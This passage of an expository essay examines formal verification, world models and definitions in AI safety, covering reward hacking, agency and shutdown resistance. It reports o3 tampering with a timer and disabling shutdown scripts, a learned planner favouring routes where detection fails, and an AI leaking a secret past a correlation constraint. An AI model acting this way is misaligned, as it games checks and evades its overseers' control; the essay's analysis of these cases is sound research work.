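Some of this criticism addresses a stronger claim than Dalrymple and colleagues make. Dickson takes a guarantee to mean a failure rate of zero, but their definition also allows a limit on the probability of failure. A commenter on Dickson's essay adds that checking a narrower property doesn't require simulating a human body. Dalrymple and colleagues' examples include a DNA synthesiser that provably cannot make certain pathogens, a computer that nobody can log into without the right credentials, and AI chips that work only in permitted places or for a limited time.

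A machine can compare each DNA order with a list of forbidden sequences, and engineers can prove that the comparison works because it involves only strings of letters. Such a proof would be useful, but it wouldn't cover a pathogen missing from the list, which AI might help someone design. The narrow claim is provable partly because it leaves out the danger that worried people most. In the discussion of *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, a supporter of Tegmark and Omohundro's approach replied that engineers can design systems from the start so that their safety is provable. This works for machines but not for viruses or human bodies, which nobody designed.

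For the parts of the world that people can't redesign, supporters rely on conservative models. If the warehouse owner allows for people who run at 5 metres per second, the robot must start braking when anyone comes within 9 metres, so it might hardly move in a busy warehouse. The same trade-off leads the Linux verifier to reject some harmless programs. How much useful work a system can still do depends on the task, and this is easier to find out for a warehouse robot than for an AI that gives medical advice. It isn't clear what a conservative limit on the effects of advice would be, short of assuming that a patient might do anything after reading it.

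A margin also protects people only from the kinds of error its designers expected. If someone steps out from behind a shelf 2 metres from the robot, the robot can't start braking at 4.5 metres, whatever walking speed the model assumes.

Dalrymple and colleagues' answer to such surprises is to put a number on them. If the world model is wrong with a probability of at most ε at each step, and a system provably meets its specification in the model for n steps, then it meets the specification in the real world with a probability of at least

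(1 − ε)ⁿ

Suppose the owner has 1,000 robots, each working 3,000 hours a year, and the model has at most a one in a million chance of being wrong in any hour. The formula then guarantees only a 5 per cent chance of a year without a violation. The true chance may be much higher, since most errors in the model will hurt nobody. To guarantee a 99 per cent chance, the owner needs an ε of about 3 in a billion. Showing this by observation alone, with 95 per cent confidence, would take about 900 million hours without an error, or 300 years of work by the whole fleet.

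The formula is correct, but the guarantee depends on ε, which puts a number on the claim that the model matches the real world. That number has to come from measurement or well-tested science. People have centuries of evidence for the laws of mechanics but much less about how customers, patients or voters behave, so a tiny ε for a model of their behaviour would be a guess.

A capable AI can also make ε larger. Suppose the robot's planner learns from experience and is rewarded for faster deliveries. It may learn to choose routes behind tall shelves, where the camera rarely detects anyone and the robot rarely has to stop. The robot would still stop every time it detects a person, as the proof requires. But it would now spend most of its time in places where the model is wrong, so an ε measured with the old planner would no longer apply. The owner would have to measure ε for the actions this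 planner chooses, and again whenever the planner changes.

Dalrymple and colleagues have a more general reply to the objection that the world is too complex to model. If an AI can carry out complicated plans reliably enough to threaten humanity, they argue, then sufficiently accurate models of the world must be possible. But carrying out a plan requires an accurate model of only the events the plan relies on, while a proof of safety has to cover every course of action the AI might take. The AI's own model might also be in a form that no person can inspect.

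Their stronger argument is that every approach to safety depends on beliefs about the world, and a world model at least makes those beliefs explicit. The record of verified software supports this. Proofs moved the problem in Hatfield-Dodds's sense, but from tens of thousands of lines of code to a few hundred, where Fonseca and colleagues could build a testing tool that detected 13 of the 16 bugs. The list of remaining assumptions is longer for the physical world, but people can still check some of them. For example, if a model assumes that nobody in a warehouse moves faster than 2 metres per second, someone can go there and check whether that is true.

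A monitor can check a proof's assumptions while the system is running. Krentsel and colleagues recommend one for every important assumption that a sensor can observe, with an agreed response if the assumption fails. Dalrymple and colleagues plan something similar for self-driving cars. In the warehouse, the monitor could record anyone who moves faster than the model assumes. By then it may be too late for the robot to stop, but the owner can change the rules before the next shift. If the robots slow down to 0.5 metres per second, a distance of 4.5 metres is enough even for people who run at 5 metres per second. The monitor won't record a box that slides off a robot onto someone's foot, because neither the specification nor the world model includes boxes.

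## How can terms be defined so that a conclusion applies to the intended subject?

The proof about the warehouse robot did not cover falling boxes because its specification defined safety as never touching anyone while moving. Every theorem about AI depends on definitions like this one, and a poor definition can make a correct proof apply to something other than the intended subject. Remmelt Ellen, who argues that advanced AI can't be controlled, sets two requirements for a definition. It must allow valid reasoning, which usually means putting it in formal terms. It must also specify how its mathematical objects correspond to things in the world, because otherwise nobody can check whether the premises are true. Ellen notes that mathematicians often explain this correspondence aloud to collaborators while writing on a whiteboard. The finished paper may not include that explanation.

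Ellen also advises researchers to define a term comprehensively, but to leave out anything they don't yet need to solve. For example, a definition of safety that covers only the effects an AI monitors would miss a lethal side effect the AI doesn't monitor. But someone who wants to know whether AI would eventually kill everyone doesn't first need a theory of human preferences, which is why Ellen and Forrest Landry define alignment in terms of survival. Ellen warns against switching between meanings halfway through an argument. An AI that tries not to kill people is different from an AI that doesn't kill them, and a proof about one may not apply to the other.

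### Replacing a vague concept with an exact one

The philosopher Rudolf Carnap gave the best-known account of this kind of definition in 1950. He called it explication, which means replacing a vague everyday concept with an exact one that serves the same purposes. He judged the replacement by four criteria:

- Similarity: people can use the new concept in most of the cases where they used the old one, though not necessarily in all.
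- Exactness: clear rules govern its use and connect it to other well-defined concepts.
- Fruitfulness: it lets people state many general laws or prove many theorems.
- Simplicity: it is as simple as the other three criteria allow.

One of Carnap's examples was "fish". People once called whales fish because they live in the sea. Zoologists adopted a narrower concept that excludes whales, because cold-blooded animals with gills have much more in common than animals that merely live in water. The new concept differed from the old one but was more fruitful.

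P. F. Strawson objected in 1963 that replacing an everyday concept with an exact scientific one changes the subject, so it won't resolve someone's puzzle about the everyday concept. He compared this to offering a physiology textbook to someone who says with a sigh that they wish they understood the human heart. Carnap replied that everyday language is like a pocket knife, useful for a hundred purposes, but that a specialised tool is better for some of them.

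Strawson's objection matters most when somebody translates a technical result back into everyday words. In 1818 a New York jury had to decide whether a law on inspecting fish oil applied to whale oil. A naturalist testified that whales aren't fish, but the jury decided that the law applied. The naturalist was right about zoology, but the dispute was about what "fish oil" meant in the law. Similarly, a theorist can define POWER as an average of achievable rewards and prove theorems about it, but people who ask whether an AI will take control of a company mean power in the everyday sense. To answer them, the theorist needs an extra premise that connects POWER to everyday power, and separate evidence for that premise.

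### Five checks on a definition

Carnap's criteria describe a good definition but not how to find one. The following checks can help:

1. Collect clear cases and clear non-cases before writing the definition.
2. State which real thing each symbol stands for.
3. Try the definition on borderline cases.
4. Derive simple consequences and see whether any of them is absurd.
5. Replace a suggestive name with a neutral one and see whether the argument still persuades.

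Suppose a theorist wants to define "resists shutdown". One clear case is a model disabling the script that would switch off its computer, as o3 sometimes did in Palisade Research's experiments. Another is an AI copying itself to a hidden server in case someone tries to delete it. A frozen laptop that does not respond to its power button clearly does not count.

The theorist first proposes that a system resists shutdown if its actions make it less likely to be off an hour later. This definition absurdly implies that a cleaning robot resists shutdown whenever it charges its battery. The theorist then counts only what a system does after somebody orders it to shut down. This excludes charging the battery, but it also excludes the AI that copied itself before the order.

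A better version defines resistance as any action that makes a shutdown order less likely to work. This classifies all these cases correctly, but the theorist still has to specify what "work" means. A text editor that takes two seconds to save a file resists shutdown if it must stop within one second, but not if it has a minute. If an AI persuades its operators not to give the order, the definition doesn't count this as resistance, which seems right if the AI gave honest reasons but wrong if it blackmailed them.

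Leaving a symbol's meaning open can reverse a conclusion. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) gives an example from research on systems that recommend online content. Such a system might push users towards extreme views, because the clicks of people with extreme views are easier to predict. Tom Everitt and others had proposed rewarding the system for the clicks predicted by a model of the user's original opinions, rather than for actual clicks. They concluded from a causal diagram that the system would have no incentive to change anyone's opinions.

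But the diagram didn't show how engineers would build the predictor. They might fit it to records of past users, whose opinions had shifted because of what the system showed them. The predictions would then depend on how recommendations change people, and a system trained on those predictions would adapt to those effects. The original conclusion might hold if the predictor were built another way. Everitt, who also co-wrote *Discovering Agents*, helped find this ambiguity in his earlier work.

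### Suggestive names

The check with neutral names comes from a 1976 memo by the computer scientist Drew McDermott. He complained that programmers gave parts of their programs names like "UNDERSTAND" or "GOAL" and then believed that the programs understood things or had goals. He suggested that they use a name such as "G0034" instead and see whether they could still convince anyone that G0034 understood something. Alex Turner's essay *Dreams of AI alignment* quotes the memo and applies the same criticism to AI safety.

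The argument that a system will seek reward because its training rewards it needs another premise, for example that the network has learned to represent the reward and aim for it. The missing premise is easier to notice if the reward is called an "update multiplier", after its role in policy-gradient training, because it is much less obvious that a network would seek a large update multiplier.

Turner thinks that much of the case for AI accidents depends on this sort of wordplay. Others agree that many of the field's terms are misleading but deny that its main arguments rely on them. They point out that a careful version of the argument still works when one replaces "reward" with "whatever led to reinforcement during training". Both sides could be right about different arguments, so the way to find out is to rewrite each one without the misleading terms and check whether its conclusion still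 follows.

### A definition of reward hacking that covers almost everything

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) gave the first formal definition of reward hacking. One of its clear cases is an AI in a boat-racing game that circled to collect power-ups instead of following the course. The designers wanted it to race well (the true reward) but trained it on points (the proxy).

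Let J₁(π) be the expected true reward of a policy π, and J₂(π) its expected proxy reward. Skalse and colleagues call the two rewards hackable, relative to a set of policies, if the set contains policies π and π′ such that

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

A proxy reward and a true reward are hackable if they rank some pair of policies in opposite orders. If no such pair exists, the rewards are unhackable, and switching to a policy that scores higher on the proxy never lowers the true reward.

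The paper's example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. Suppose the owner values these at 1, 1.5 and 2, but the proxy gives 1 point for each room. If the robot either cleans a room or doesn't, the rewards are unhackable, because any two rooms are worth more to the owner than any single room. If the kitchen is worth 3 instead, the rewards are hackable, because the proxy ranks cleaning the attic and bedroom above cleaning only the kitchen, by 2 to 1, while the owner prefers the kitchen, by 3 to 2.5.

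Now suppose the kitchen's value is back at 2 and the robot can act at random. One policy always cleans the attic and cleans the bedroom 10 per cent of the time, which earns 1.1 on the proxy and is worth 1.15 to the owner. Another cleans only the kitchen, which earns 1 on the proxy and is worth 2 to the owner. The first policy scores higher on the proxy but is worth less to the owner, so allowing random behaviour makes the rewards hackable without changing either of them.

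For almost every pair of rewards, some change to the policy raises the proxy reward and lowers the true reward. A policy's expected reward is the sum of each reward multiplied by how often the policy collects it, with later rewards discounted. For the cleaning robot, a given small change to the policy therefore has the same effect whatever the starting policy. If the robot becomes 3 percentage points more likely to clean the attic and 2 points less likely to clean the kitchen, the proxy rises by 0.01 and the true reward falls by 0.01. Such a change exists unless the two rewards rank all policies in the same order or one of them is constant.

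Skalse and colleagues prove this for any set that contains some policy together with all sufficiently small variations on it. The result still holds if we consider only policies that are nearly optimal for the proxy, or only those that are nearly deterministic, since both sets contain such a policy and its variations. The paper's abstract overstates the result by allowing only the case where one reward is constant, while the theorem also allows two rewards that rank every policy alike.

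The paper's theorem for finite sets of policies is more hopeful. Under this theorem, if at least two of the policies behave differently, every reward has an unhackable partner that isn't constant and ranks the policies differently. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) points out that the theorem needs another condition. For example, it fails when there are only two policies, because two rewards that aren't constant on them either rank them the same way or rank them in opposite orders, which makes the rewards hackable. The corrected theorem requires that the policies' visit counts, meaning how often each policy takes each action in each state, don't all lie on one straight line.

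The same paper extends the idea to world models, calling one exploitable if it ranks two policies in the opposite order to the real environment. It proves that exploitability, too, is essentially unavoidable for large sets of policies. It then relaxes the definition by a tolerance ε and derives how far ahead an agent can plan without exceeding that tolerance.

The definition of hackability is exact and fruitful, but it covers almost every imperfect proxy, so it applies to both the boat and a robot that does its job well. Skalse and colleagues call it "arguably too strict". One reason is that it treats the two rewards symmetrically. A dishwashing robot's reward is hackable if some policy leaves the dishes dirty but solves climate change, even though the robot is very unlikely to discover such a policy while learning to wash dishes.

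The theorem shows that a reward function that leaves out a few details is almost never guaranteed to be safe. But Skalse and colleagues go further when they write that learned rewards are almost certainly hackable, "and so cannot be safely optimized". They also say that hackability is far from a guarantee of hacking. Calling such rewards "misordered" instead of "hackable" makes this difference easier to see. A learned reward seems very likely to misorder some pair of policies, but that doesn't mean a training program will ever move from the better policy to the worse one.

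### Redefining it with a base policy

One way to make the definition less strict is to apply it to fewer policies. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) applies it to two, a policy optimised for the proxy and a reference policy. The rewards are then hackable only if the optimised policy is worse than the reference policy under the true reward.

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) develops a new definition of reward hacking from cases it must handle. Training a language model too hard on a learned reward eventually makes it produce nonsense, which is a clear case of reward hacking. Training a system on the negative of the true reward will lower the true reward, but this isn't reward hacking, because nobody would have thought the negative was a reasonable proxy. Most people also wouldn't call it hacking if optimisation produced mediocre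 results. A definition therefore needs a test for reasonable proxies and a threshold below which results count as a failure.

Laidlaw and colleagues define "proxy" and "reward hacking" relative to a base policy, such as the way people normally drive. A reward is a proxy if it correlates positively with the true reward across the states and actions that occur under the base policy. Reward hacking happens when a policy optimised for that proxy earns less true reward than the base policy.

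Laidlaw and colleagues tested the definition in five simulated environments, including one in which a few self-driving cars help to regulate traffic among human drivers. The true reward is the negative of everyone's total commuting time, and the proxy is average speed. The two are correlated in ordinary traffic. But when the self-driving cars were optimised for average speed, they learned to block the ramps onto the highway, so that highway traffic moved freely while the cars on the ramps waited indefinitely. The true reward fell from about −2,300 under the base policy to about −57,000. Optimising a correlated proxy also brought the true reward below the base policy's in the other four environments.

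The new definition also leads to a useful theorem:

gain in true reward ≥ [gain in proxy reward − √((1 − r²)χ²)] / r

Both gains are relative to the base policy, in standard deviations of the respective reward under that policy. The quantity χ² measures how far the new policy's states and actions depart from those of the base policy. Suppose r is 0.8. If a policy gains 0.4 standard deviations on the proxy with a χ² of 0.25, the true reward must rise by at least 0.125 standard deviations. But if it gains 1 standard deviation on the proxy with a χ² of 4, the lower limit is −0.25, so the true reward might fall.

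When Laidlaw and colleagues added a penalty based on this formula in the traffic simulator, the true reward rose to about −1,150, better than the base policy's. Training directly on the true reward gave about −930. The theorem gives no guarantee for a policy that does something the base policy never does, but unlike the stricter definition, it shows engineers what to measure.

This definition still needs a correspondence claim for the "true reward". In the language model experiment, Laidlaw and colleagues used a large reward model's score as the true reward and a smaller one's score as the proxy. They didn't train a model on the larger one's score because they found that, with enough optimisation, a model could hack that too. So the experiment shows that their penalty protects the larger reward model's score, which is also a proxy for what people want.

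The choice of base policy can also exclude a clear case of reward hacking. When METR asked o3 to speed up a program, it tampered with the timer. Suppose the true reward is the real increase in speed, and the base policy is a weaker model that leaves the program as it is. If o3 only changes the timer, it earns the same true reward as the base policy, so the definition doesn't count this as reward hacking. The same behavior would count if the base policy were a competent engineer, because o3 would then do worse than the base policy. Anyone who uses this definition to report how often a model hacks its reward should also report the base policy.

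### Is a thermostat an agent?

Researchers have disagreed for decades about what "agent" means. As *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition* (2025) notes, Michael Wooldridge and Nicholas Jennings wrote in 1995 that people used the term widely but couldn't agree on a definition. Two formal definitions show how much careful definitions can differ.

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, build on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea that people explain some things by their mechanisms and others by their beliefs and desires. An observer can describe any system as a device, which follows a rule from inputs to outputs, or as an agent, which pursues a goal. Orseau and colleagues use Bayes' rule to calculate which description explains the observed behaviour better. If both are equally likely at the start,

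P(agent) = A / (A + D)

Here A is the probability of the behaviour if the system is an agent, averaged over the agent's possible goals, and D is its probability if the system is a device, averaged over the device's possible rules.

They tried this on a triangle that moves around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. When the triangle went straight to a balloon, the odds were more than 900 to 1 that it was an agent. When it ran in circles for 25 steps, the odds were more than 200 million to 1 that it was a device. A triangle that took 66 steps to reach a balloon only 36 steps away still counted as an agent, because the balloon was hard to reach by accident.

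The results depend on which descriptions the observer allows. The method classified a triangle that followed the walls as a device, but the only goals on the list were the four balloons. An observer who added "stay away from walls" to the list might have got a less decisive answer. Because the method has only two categories, it also classified a triangle that moved at random as a device, with a probability of 92 per cent, although no rule predicted its moves well.

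Kenton and colleagues define an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects. Their example is a mouse in the middle of a row of three icy squares. It goes the way it chooses 75 per cent of the time and slips the other way 25 per cent of the time. There is cheese on the right with probability 0.9 and otherwise on the left, so choosing right gets the cheese with probability

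0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7

If experimenters usually put the cheese on the left instead, and give the mouse enough trials to learn this, it will start choosing left. It will also switch if the ice makes it slip 75 per cent of the time. If they then make its choice irrelevant to where it ends up, it should stop responding to changes in the cheese's position. This indicates that it had been adapting to get the cheese. By contrast, a rock that happens to block a pipe won't grow if the pipe gets wider, so it isn't an agent.

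Orseau and colleagues treat a thermostat as a borderline case of an agent, because its behavior can be described about equally simply as a rule ("if the room is colder than the setting, start heating") or as a goal ("keep the room close to the setting"). For Kenton and colleagues, whether it is an agent depends on what counts as the system. If someone replaces the heater with a cooler, the thermostat will still switch it on when the room is cold, so the thermostat alone isn't an agent. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the cooler, so the thermostat together with the process that created it is an agent. Similarly, Kenton and colleagues regard the training process of most reinforcement learning systems as an agent, but not the policy it produces.

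The two definitions conflict more sharply over one of the Go program AlphaGo's networks, which can choose strong moves without searching ahead. Orseau and colleagues think there is a strong case for describing this network in terms of goals, because "it wants to win at Go" is far shorter than a list of its weights. But if the rules changed so that the player with less territory won, the frozen network would still choose moves that surround territory, so it fails Kenton and colleagues' test.

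### Applying both definitions to a language model

Both papers predate today's language model agents, so their definitions have to be applied to these systems afresh. Consider a model that books trips by sending commands to an airline's website. Under Orseau and colleagues' definition, an observer would compare how well its commands are predicted by simple rules and by goals such as "find the cheapest flight that fits the calendar". During a long booking, the goal would probably predict the commands much better, so the model would count as an agent. If the same model is reciting the alphabet, a simple rule predicts its output perfectly. Whether the model counts as an agent can therefore change from one task to the next, and also depends on the observer's list of goals and rules.

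To apply the other definition, experimenters could swap the effects of the "confirm" and "cancel" commands. If the model doesn't know about the swap and never sees the results, it will cancel the trips it was supposed to book, much like the thermostat with the cooler. But if the prompt mentions the swap, a capable model will probably use the other command, even though its weights are the same. Kenton and colleagues count humans as agents because humans usually adapt when suitably informed, and note that people can be informed in ordinary language. A language model can be informed that way too, so it may pass the test without retraining, unlike the network in AlphaGo. As a control, the experimenters should also disable both commands, tell the model that they are disabled, and check that the swap no longer affects which one it uses.

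Kenton and colleagues object that Orseau and colleagues consider only what a system actually does and so could mistake a lucky coincidence for a purpose. But Kenton and colleagues' own results depend on which variables the modeller includes. If the model of the mouse includes the mouse's position but not the cheese, their algorithm labels the position as what the mouse wants.

In the forum discussion of *Discovering Agents*, one commenter argued that the paper moves too freely between a mathematical model and the real world. An experimenter in the model can alter the mechanism behind every variable, but nobody can directly alter how a real person's opinions respond to what they read, so the experimenter has to guess at that mechanism from behaviour. The commenter also thought that "agent" carries too many associations and that "consequentialist" would be a better name.

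### When independent definitions agree

Turing's analysis of computation is the standard example of a successful definition. In 1928 David Hilbert and Wilhelm Ackermann asked for a mechanical procedure that could decide whether any given statement of formal logic is valid. Proving that no such procedure exists required an exact definition of "mechanical procedure", because the proof had to cover procedures nobody had thought of yet.

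An earlier candidate definition of "computable" had already proved too narrow. It included only the primitive recursive functions, which are roughly those that a program can compute using only loops whose number of repetitions is known before they start. Ackermann found a function that grows too fast for any such program to compute, but everyone could agree that it was computable, because a clerk with enough time could work out any of its values by following simple rules.

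In 1936 Turing considered what a clerk does when calculating with pencil and paper. The clerk can distinguish only a finite number of symbols, see a limited number at once, and be in a finite number of states of mind. Each step depends only on the symbols in view and the current state of mind. Turing described a simple machine that works within these limits and argued that it could compute anything the clerk could.

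Others had started from very different ideas. Alonzo Church used a system for defining functions by substitution, and Kurt Gödel, following a suggestion by Jacques Herbrand, used systems of equations. Church, Stephen Kleene and Turing proved that all three definitions cover exactly the same functions. The claim that these are the functions a clerk could compute is now called the Church–Turing thesis. Nobody can prove it the way they proved the equivalence, because "what a clerk could compute" is an informal idea.

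The agreement is good evidence that the definitions didn't just reflect one mathematician's preferences. But Gödel had found Church's proposal unsatisfactory when he first heard it, and it was Turing's analysis that convinced him. The analysis explained why a definition in terms of machines should cover everything a clerk can do, so it supplied both the exactness and the correspondence that Ellen requires. It covers what people could compute with unlimited time and paper, not what they could compute in practice.

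### The search for "true names"

John Wentworth, an agent foundations researcher, hopes to repeat this success for concepts such as agency and human values. He calls a mathematical definition a "true name" if it keeps its intended meaning even under pressure from a powerful optimiser. Most proxies lack this property, as average speed did in the traffic simulator. If researchers had the true names of the things they care about, they could optimise for those things or prove theorems about them without worrying that the result would apply to something else.

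A message can reveal a secret even when its correlation with the secret is zero. Suppose an AI knows a secret number, equally likely to be −1, 0 or 1. To stop it from revealing the number, its developers train it so that its messages have no correlation with the number. The AI can still send the number's square. The correlation is zero, since −1 and 1 both give 1, but anyone who receives a 0 knows the secret. Mutual information, Claude Shannon's measure, is about 0.92 bits in this case. If the mutual information between the message and the secret is zero, nobody can learn anything about the secret from the message by any method.

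Even mutual information needs a correspondence claim. Suppose a spy encrypts the answer "yes" or "no" by scrambling each letter with its own random key. For a message of a given length, the scrambled letters carry no information about the original ones, but an eavesdropper can count them, and three letters mean "yes". Shannon's mathematics is right, but the spy applied it only to the letters and not to the message's length, much as seL4's proof did not cover how long operations take. A true name therefore protects people from an optimiser only if they apply it to everything the optimiser can affect.

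For "agent", the obvious test is whether independent definitions agree, as they did for computation. Orseau and colleagues started from how an observer explains behaviour, and Kenton and colleagues started from cause and effect, but they reach different answers about whether AlphaGo's network is an agent. Early disagreement doesn't rule out Wentworth's hope, because early definitions of computation disagreed too. But mathematicians could settle that dispute by pointing to Ackermann's function, which a clerk could plainly compute. Nobody has a comparable way to settle whether AlphaGo's network is an agent, since people who know exactly how it works can still disagree.

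Until someone finds a definition that settles such cases, naming the specific property an argument depends on is safer. If "it wants to win" describes the Go network's play well, that is enough to predict its next move in an ordinary game, but predicting what it will do after the rules change requires knowing whether it can adapt.

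## What is gained and lost when an argument is written as a full proof?

Once the terms of an argument are exact, its author can write out every premise and step. Remmelt Ellen described a drawback of doing this when a forum reader asked for a simple model of the argument that he and Forrest Landry make about uncontrollable AI. Ellen replied that a toy model is easy to read but isn't fully specified. A fully specified argument makes readers follow a long chain of reasoning, perhaps in a formal language they don't know, and many give up. The forum reader came to agree that a full version was probably not worth the effort, since the people it might persuade would already accept a sensible informal argument, but still thought that even an incomplete toy model would help a lot in explaining the idea.

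### How readers received Landry's argument

Landry, who has a background in analytic philosophy, writes in his own analytic notation instead of mathematical symbols. He puts the parts of a sentence on separate lines so that readers can examine each claim. One critic complained that the result looked like a poem. The critic scanned a 134-page version of Landry's 517-page metaphysics book, couldn't make sense of it, and thought several statements sounded wrong. The critic found about 50 pages of Landry's articles more coherent but far too confident, and said they misused words such as "entropy". Landry also uses "proof", "theorem" and "axiom" in unusual senses.

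One critic argued that anyone who claims to have demonstrated something must explain it in a clear and standard way. Pseudoscientists often write something inscrutable and then point out that nobody has refuted it, but a reader who tried to refute every such text would have time for nothing else.

Ellen thought readers judged the work by its appearance and misunderstood its reasoning. He thought they expected a mathematical proof about an idealised world, while Landry was reasoning from physical premises about an uncertain one. Ellen said one established researcher had picked out a statement of the conclusion, misread it and dismissed the whole project. A grant investigator had also warned him that few AI safety researchers would read a formal proof of impossibility, because they would not want to believe it. He and Landry eventually wrote "formal reasoning" instead of "proof".

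Ellen was right that an odd layout is not an error. But he also relied on social signals when he asked why Anders Sandberg would work with a crank and mentioned that Landry's work had received a $170,000 grant. These are reasonable grounds for considering an argument, but they don't show that any step in it is correct. Ellen also conceded the critic's main point, agreeing that researchers couldn't be expected to check the reasoning in Landry's own framework and that insisting on it would have been a red flag.

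Ellen compared the difficulty to that of Kurt Gödel's paper on incompleteness, which also used a new formal language and would have been hard for most mathematicians to read. The comparison probably supports the critic more, because Gödel based his language on a system that logicians already knew, and John von Neumann worked out an important consequence by himself within three months of first hearing about the result.

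The discussion went better in ordinary English. The critic asked why failures would build up until they killed everyone, when people and machines in a chip factory notice errors and correct them. Ellen replied that today's factories have to be safe enough for the people who keep them running, but fully automated ones would not need to be. Other people can look into this disagreement about a premise without learning Landry's notation.

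### One argument in three forms

A short argument about shutdown shows what each level of rigour adds. In prose, it might go like this: an agent can't finish its task if somebody switches it off, so an agent that wants to finish will block the off switch. Anyone can read this, and many people will feel that something is missing, but it is hard for them to say which part they reject. The same argument with numbered premises is easier to criticise:

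1. The agent takes the action that gives it the best chance of finishing its task.
2. It is less likely to finish if somebody switches it off.
3. Blocking the switch makes it less likely that somebody switches it off.
4. Therefore, the agent blocks the switch.

When an argument is written as a full proof, readers can point to the premise that is false of a particular system. For example, Rajamanoharan and Nanda found that models stopped resisting shutdown when told that allowing it took priority over their task. Premise 1 was therefore false of those models under that instruction.

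The list looks valid, but a formula shows that it isn't. Let s be the chance that somebody switches the agent off, f its chance of finishing if it stays on, and g its chance of finishing if it doesn't. Its overall chance of finishing is

(1 − s)f + sg

If blocking the switch lowers s from s₁ to s₂, this chance rises by (s₁ − s₂)(f − g), which is positive by premises 2 and 3. But the calculation uses the same f and g for both actions, so it assumes that blocking the switch has no other effect on the task, which is not among the premises. Suppose f is 0.9, g is 0 and s is 0.1. An agent that ignores the switch has an 81 per cent chance of finishing. If blocking it removes all risk of shutdown but takes so long that f falls to 0.8, the chance is only 80 per cent, and the agent does better to leave the switch alone. The calculation also compares only two actions, and a third, such as asking for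 another hour, might be better than both.

In Lean, the theorem and its proof look like this:

```
import Mathlib

theorem blocking_helps (f g s₁ s₂ : ℝ) (h₁ : g < f) (h₂ : s₂ < s₁) :
    (1 - s₁) * f + s₁ * g < (1 - s₂) * f + s₂ * g := by
  nlinarith [mul_pos (sub_pos.mpr h₁) (sub_pos.mpr h₂)]
```

Lean uses the last line to prove the statement above it. Readers no longer have to trust the algebra, but only the theorem's name mentions an agent or a switch. The same theorem shows that a café that earns more on dry days will earn more, on average, in a town with less rain. Premise 1 has also disappeared, because the theorem compares two numbers and doesn't specify what any agent does. In this case, writing the formula exposed the missing premise, and Lean added only certainty about algebra that few people would get wrong.

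Two widely read arguments about AI catastrophe have numbered premises but no full proof. One is Rob Bensinger's *An artificially structured argument for expecting AGI ruin*, written after the philosopher David Chalmers asked for a standard version of the case for "AGI ruin" with explicit premises and a conclusion. It is about AI that can reason about the hard sciences roughly as well as people can. Three premises describe what Bensinger expects "as a strong default": such AI will want to kill everyone if it can, unless it values human survival for its own sake; it won't value human survival; and early versions will be capable enough to succeed. Another premise is that the breakthroughs or global coordination that could prevent this are very unlikely to arrive in time. The last is that, if all this holds, ruin is very likely.

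That remaining premise makes the argument valid, but only by assuming the inference. If the three defaults were independent and each had a 90 per cent chance of holding, the chance that all three hold would be only 73 per cent. Readers may well dispute whether that makes ruin "very likely". Numbering the claims still helps, because a defender can see exactly which one an objection targets. Thorstad's objection that agents may seek useful things without disempowering humanity, for example, applies to a subclaim that Bensinger labels 1b. Bensinger also warns that people's real reason for expecting ruin is a large collection of evidence rather than a deduction. Refuting one premise may therefore change few minds.

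Carlsmith's report on power-seeking AI gives each of its six premises a probability on the assumption that the earlier ones are true. In the original version, these probabilities multiply to about 5 per cent. A reader who would raise one probability from 40 to 80 per cent can see that the answer doubles. But the answer also depends on how many steps the author divides the argument into. If people are unwilling to give any step more than 90 per cent, an argument with ten steps can't get above 35 per cent, however strong it is.

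### What readers do for a proof

In 1979 the computer scientists Richard DeMillo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis argued that mathematicians come to trust a theorem through a social process, in which they read the proof, explain it to each other, simplify it and use it in their own work. The three doubted that anybody would do this for proofs that computer programs are correct, because such proofs are long and dull. In *The Industrialization of Noise* (2026), DeMillo and Lipton apply the same argument to 722 AI-written mathematical manuscripts that OpenAI released in October 2026. The manuscripts contain full or partial solutions to 372 open problems. DeMillo and Lipton call the release a form of pollution, because people don't have enough attention to separate the important results from the rest.

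The social process may no longer be available for software. Gavran (2026), in *The Case Against Formal Verification, 50 Years Later*, points out that AI agents now write programs that people don't fully understand, so developers need another way to be sure the programs are correct. These agents also make verification faster.

Safety engineers have had a similar debate about the arguments in safety cases. In *Formal Assurance Arguments: A Solution in Search of a Problem?* (2015), Patrick Graydon surveyed proposals to write these arguments in formal logic, asked whether the benefits outweighed the drawbacks, and proposed experiments to find out. Fewer people can read formal logic than ordinary prose, so a formal version might exclude the engineers and managers most likely to notice a bad assumption. Formal logic also misses some common mistakes, such as using one word in two senses. Suppose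 a safety case says that every certified brake stops the robot within a second, and that this brake is certified. A proof checker would accept the conclusion that this brake stops the robot within a second, even if the first "certified" meant that somebody had tested the brake under load and the second meant only that the supplier had filled in a form.

A proof can also impress people who don't ask what it proves. In *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship* (2018), Zachary Lipton and Jacob Steinhardt criticise "mathiness", meaning mathematics that impresses or confuses readers instead of clarifying. One of their examples is the paper that introduced Adam, a popular method for training neural networks. The paper included a theorem about convex problems, in which any solution that can't be improved by small changes is the best one overall. Training a neural network is not a convex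 problem, so the theorem didn't cover Adam's main use. Other researchers later found that the proof was wrong, but engineers kept using Adam because it worked.

Weatherall and Wolfson (2024), in *Correctness, Artificial Intelligence, and the Epistemic Value of Mathematical Proof*, go further and argue that formal correctness is neither sufficient nor necessary for a proof to be valuable. They call a proof formally correct if someone could translate it into a formal proof system. Correctness isn't sufficient because a correct proof may concern something no mathematician cares about, or give no idea of why the theorem is true. They quote the mathematician Yuri Manin, who thought the main difficulty in checking a proof usually lies in poor or missing definitions. Readers, like Landry's critic, have more trouble working out what the author means than deciding whether it is right.

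Weatherall and Wolfson use Henri Poincaré's *Analysis Situs* of 1895 to show that correctness isn't necessary. The work founded algebraic topology, now a major field of mathematics, even though it had many errors. One of its false claims led Poincaré to the Poincaré conjecture, which stimulated a century of research before Grigori Perelman proved it. Weatherall and Wolfson concede that an argument nobody could formalise in any system probably shouldn't count as a proof, so this part of their case is largely about the value of productive mistakes.

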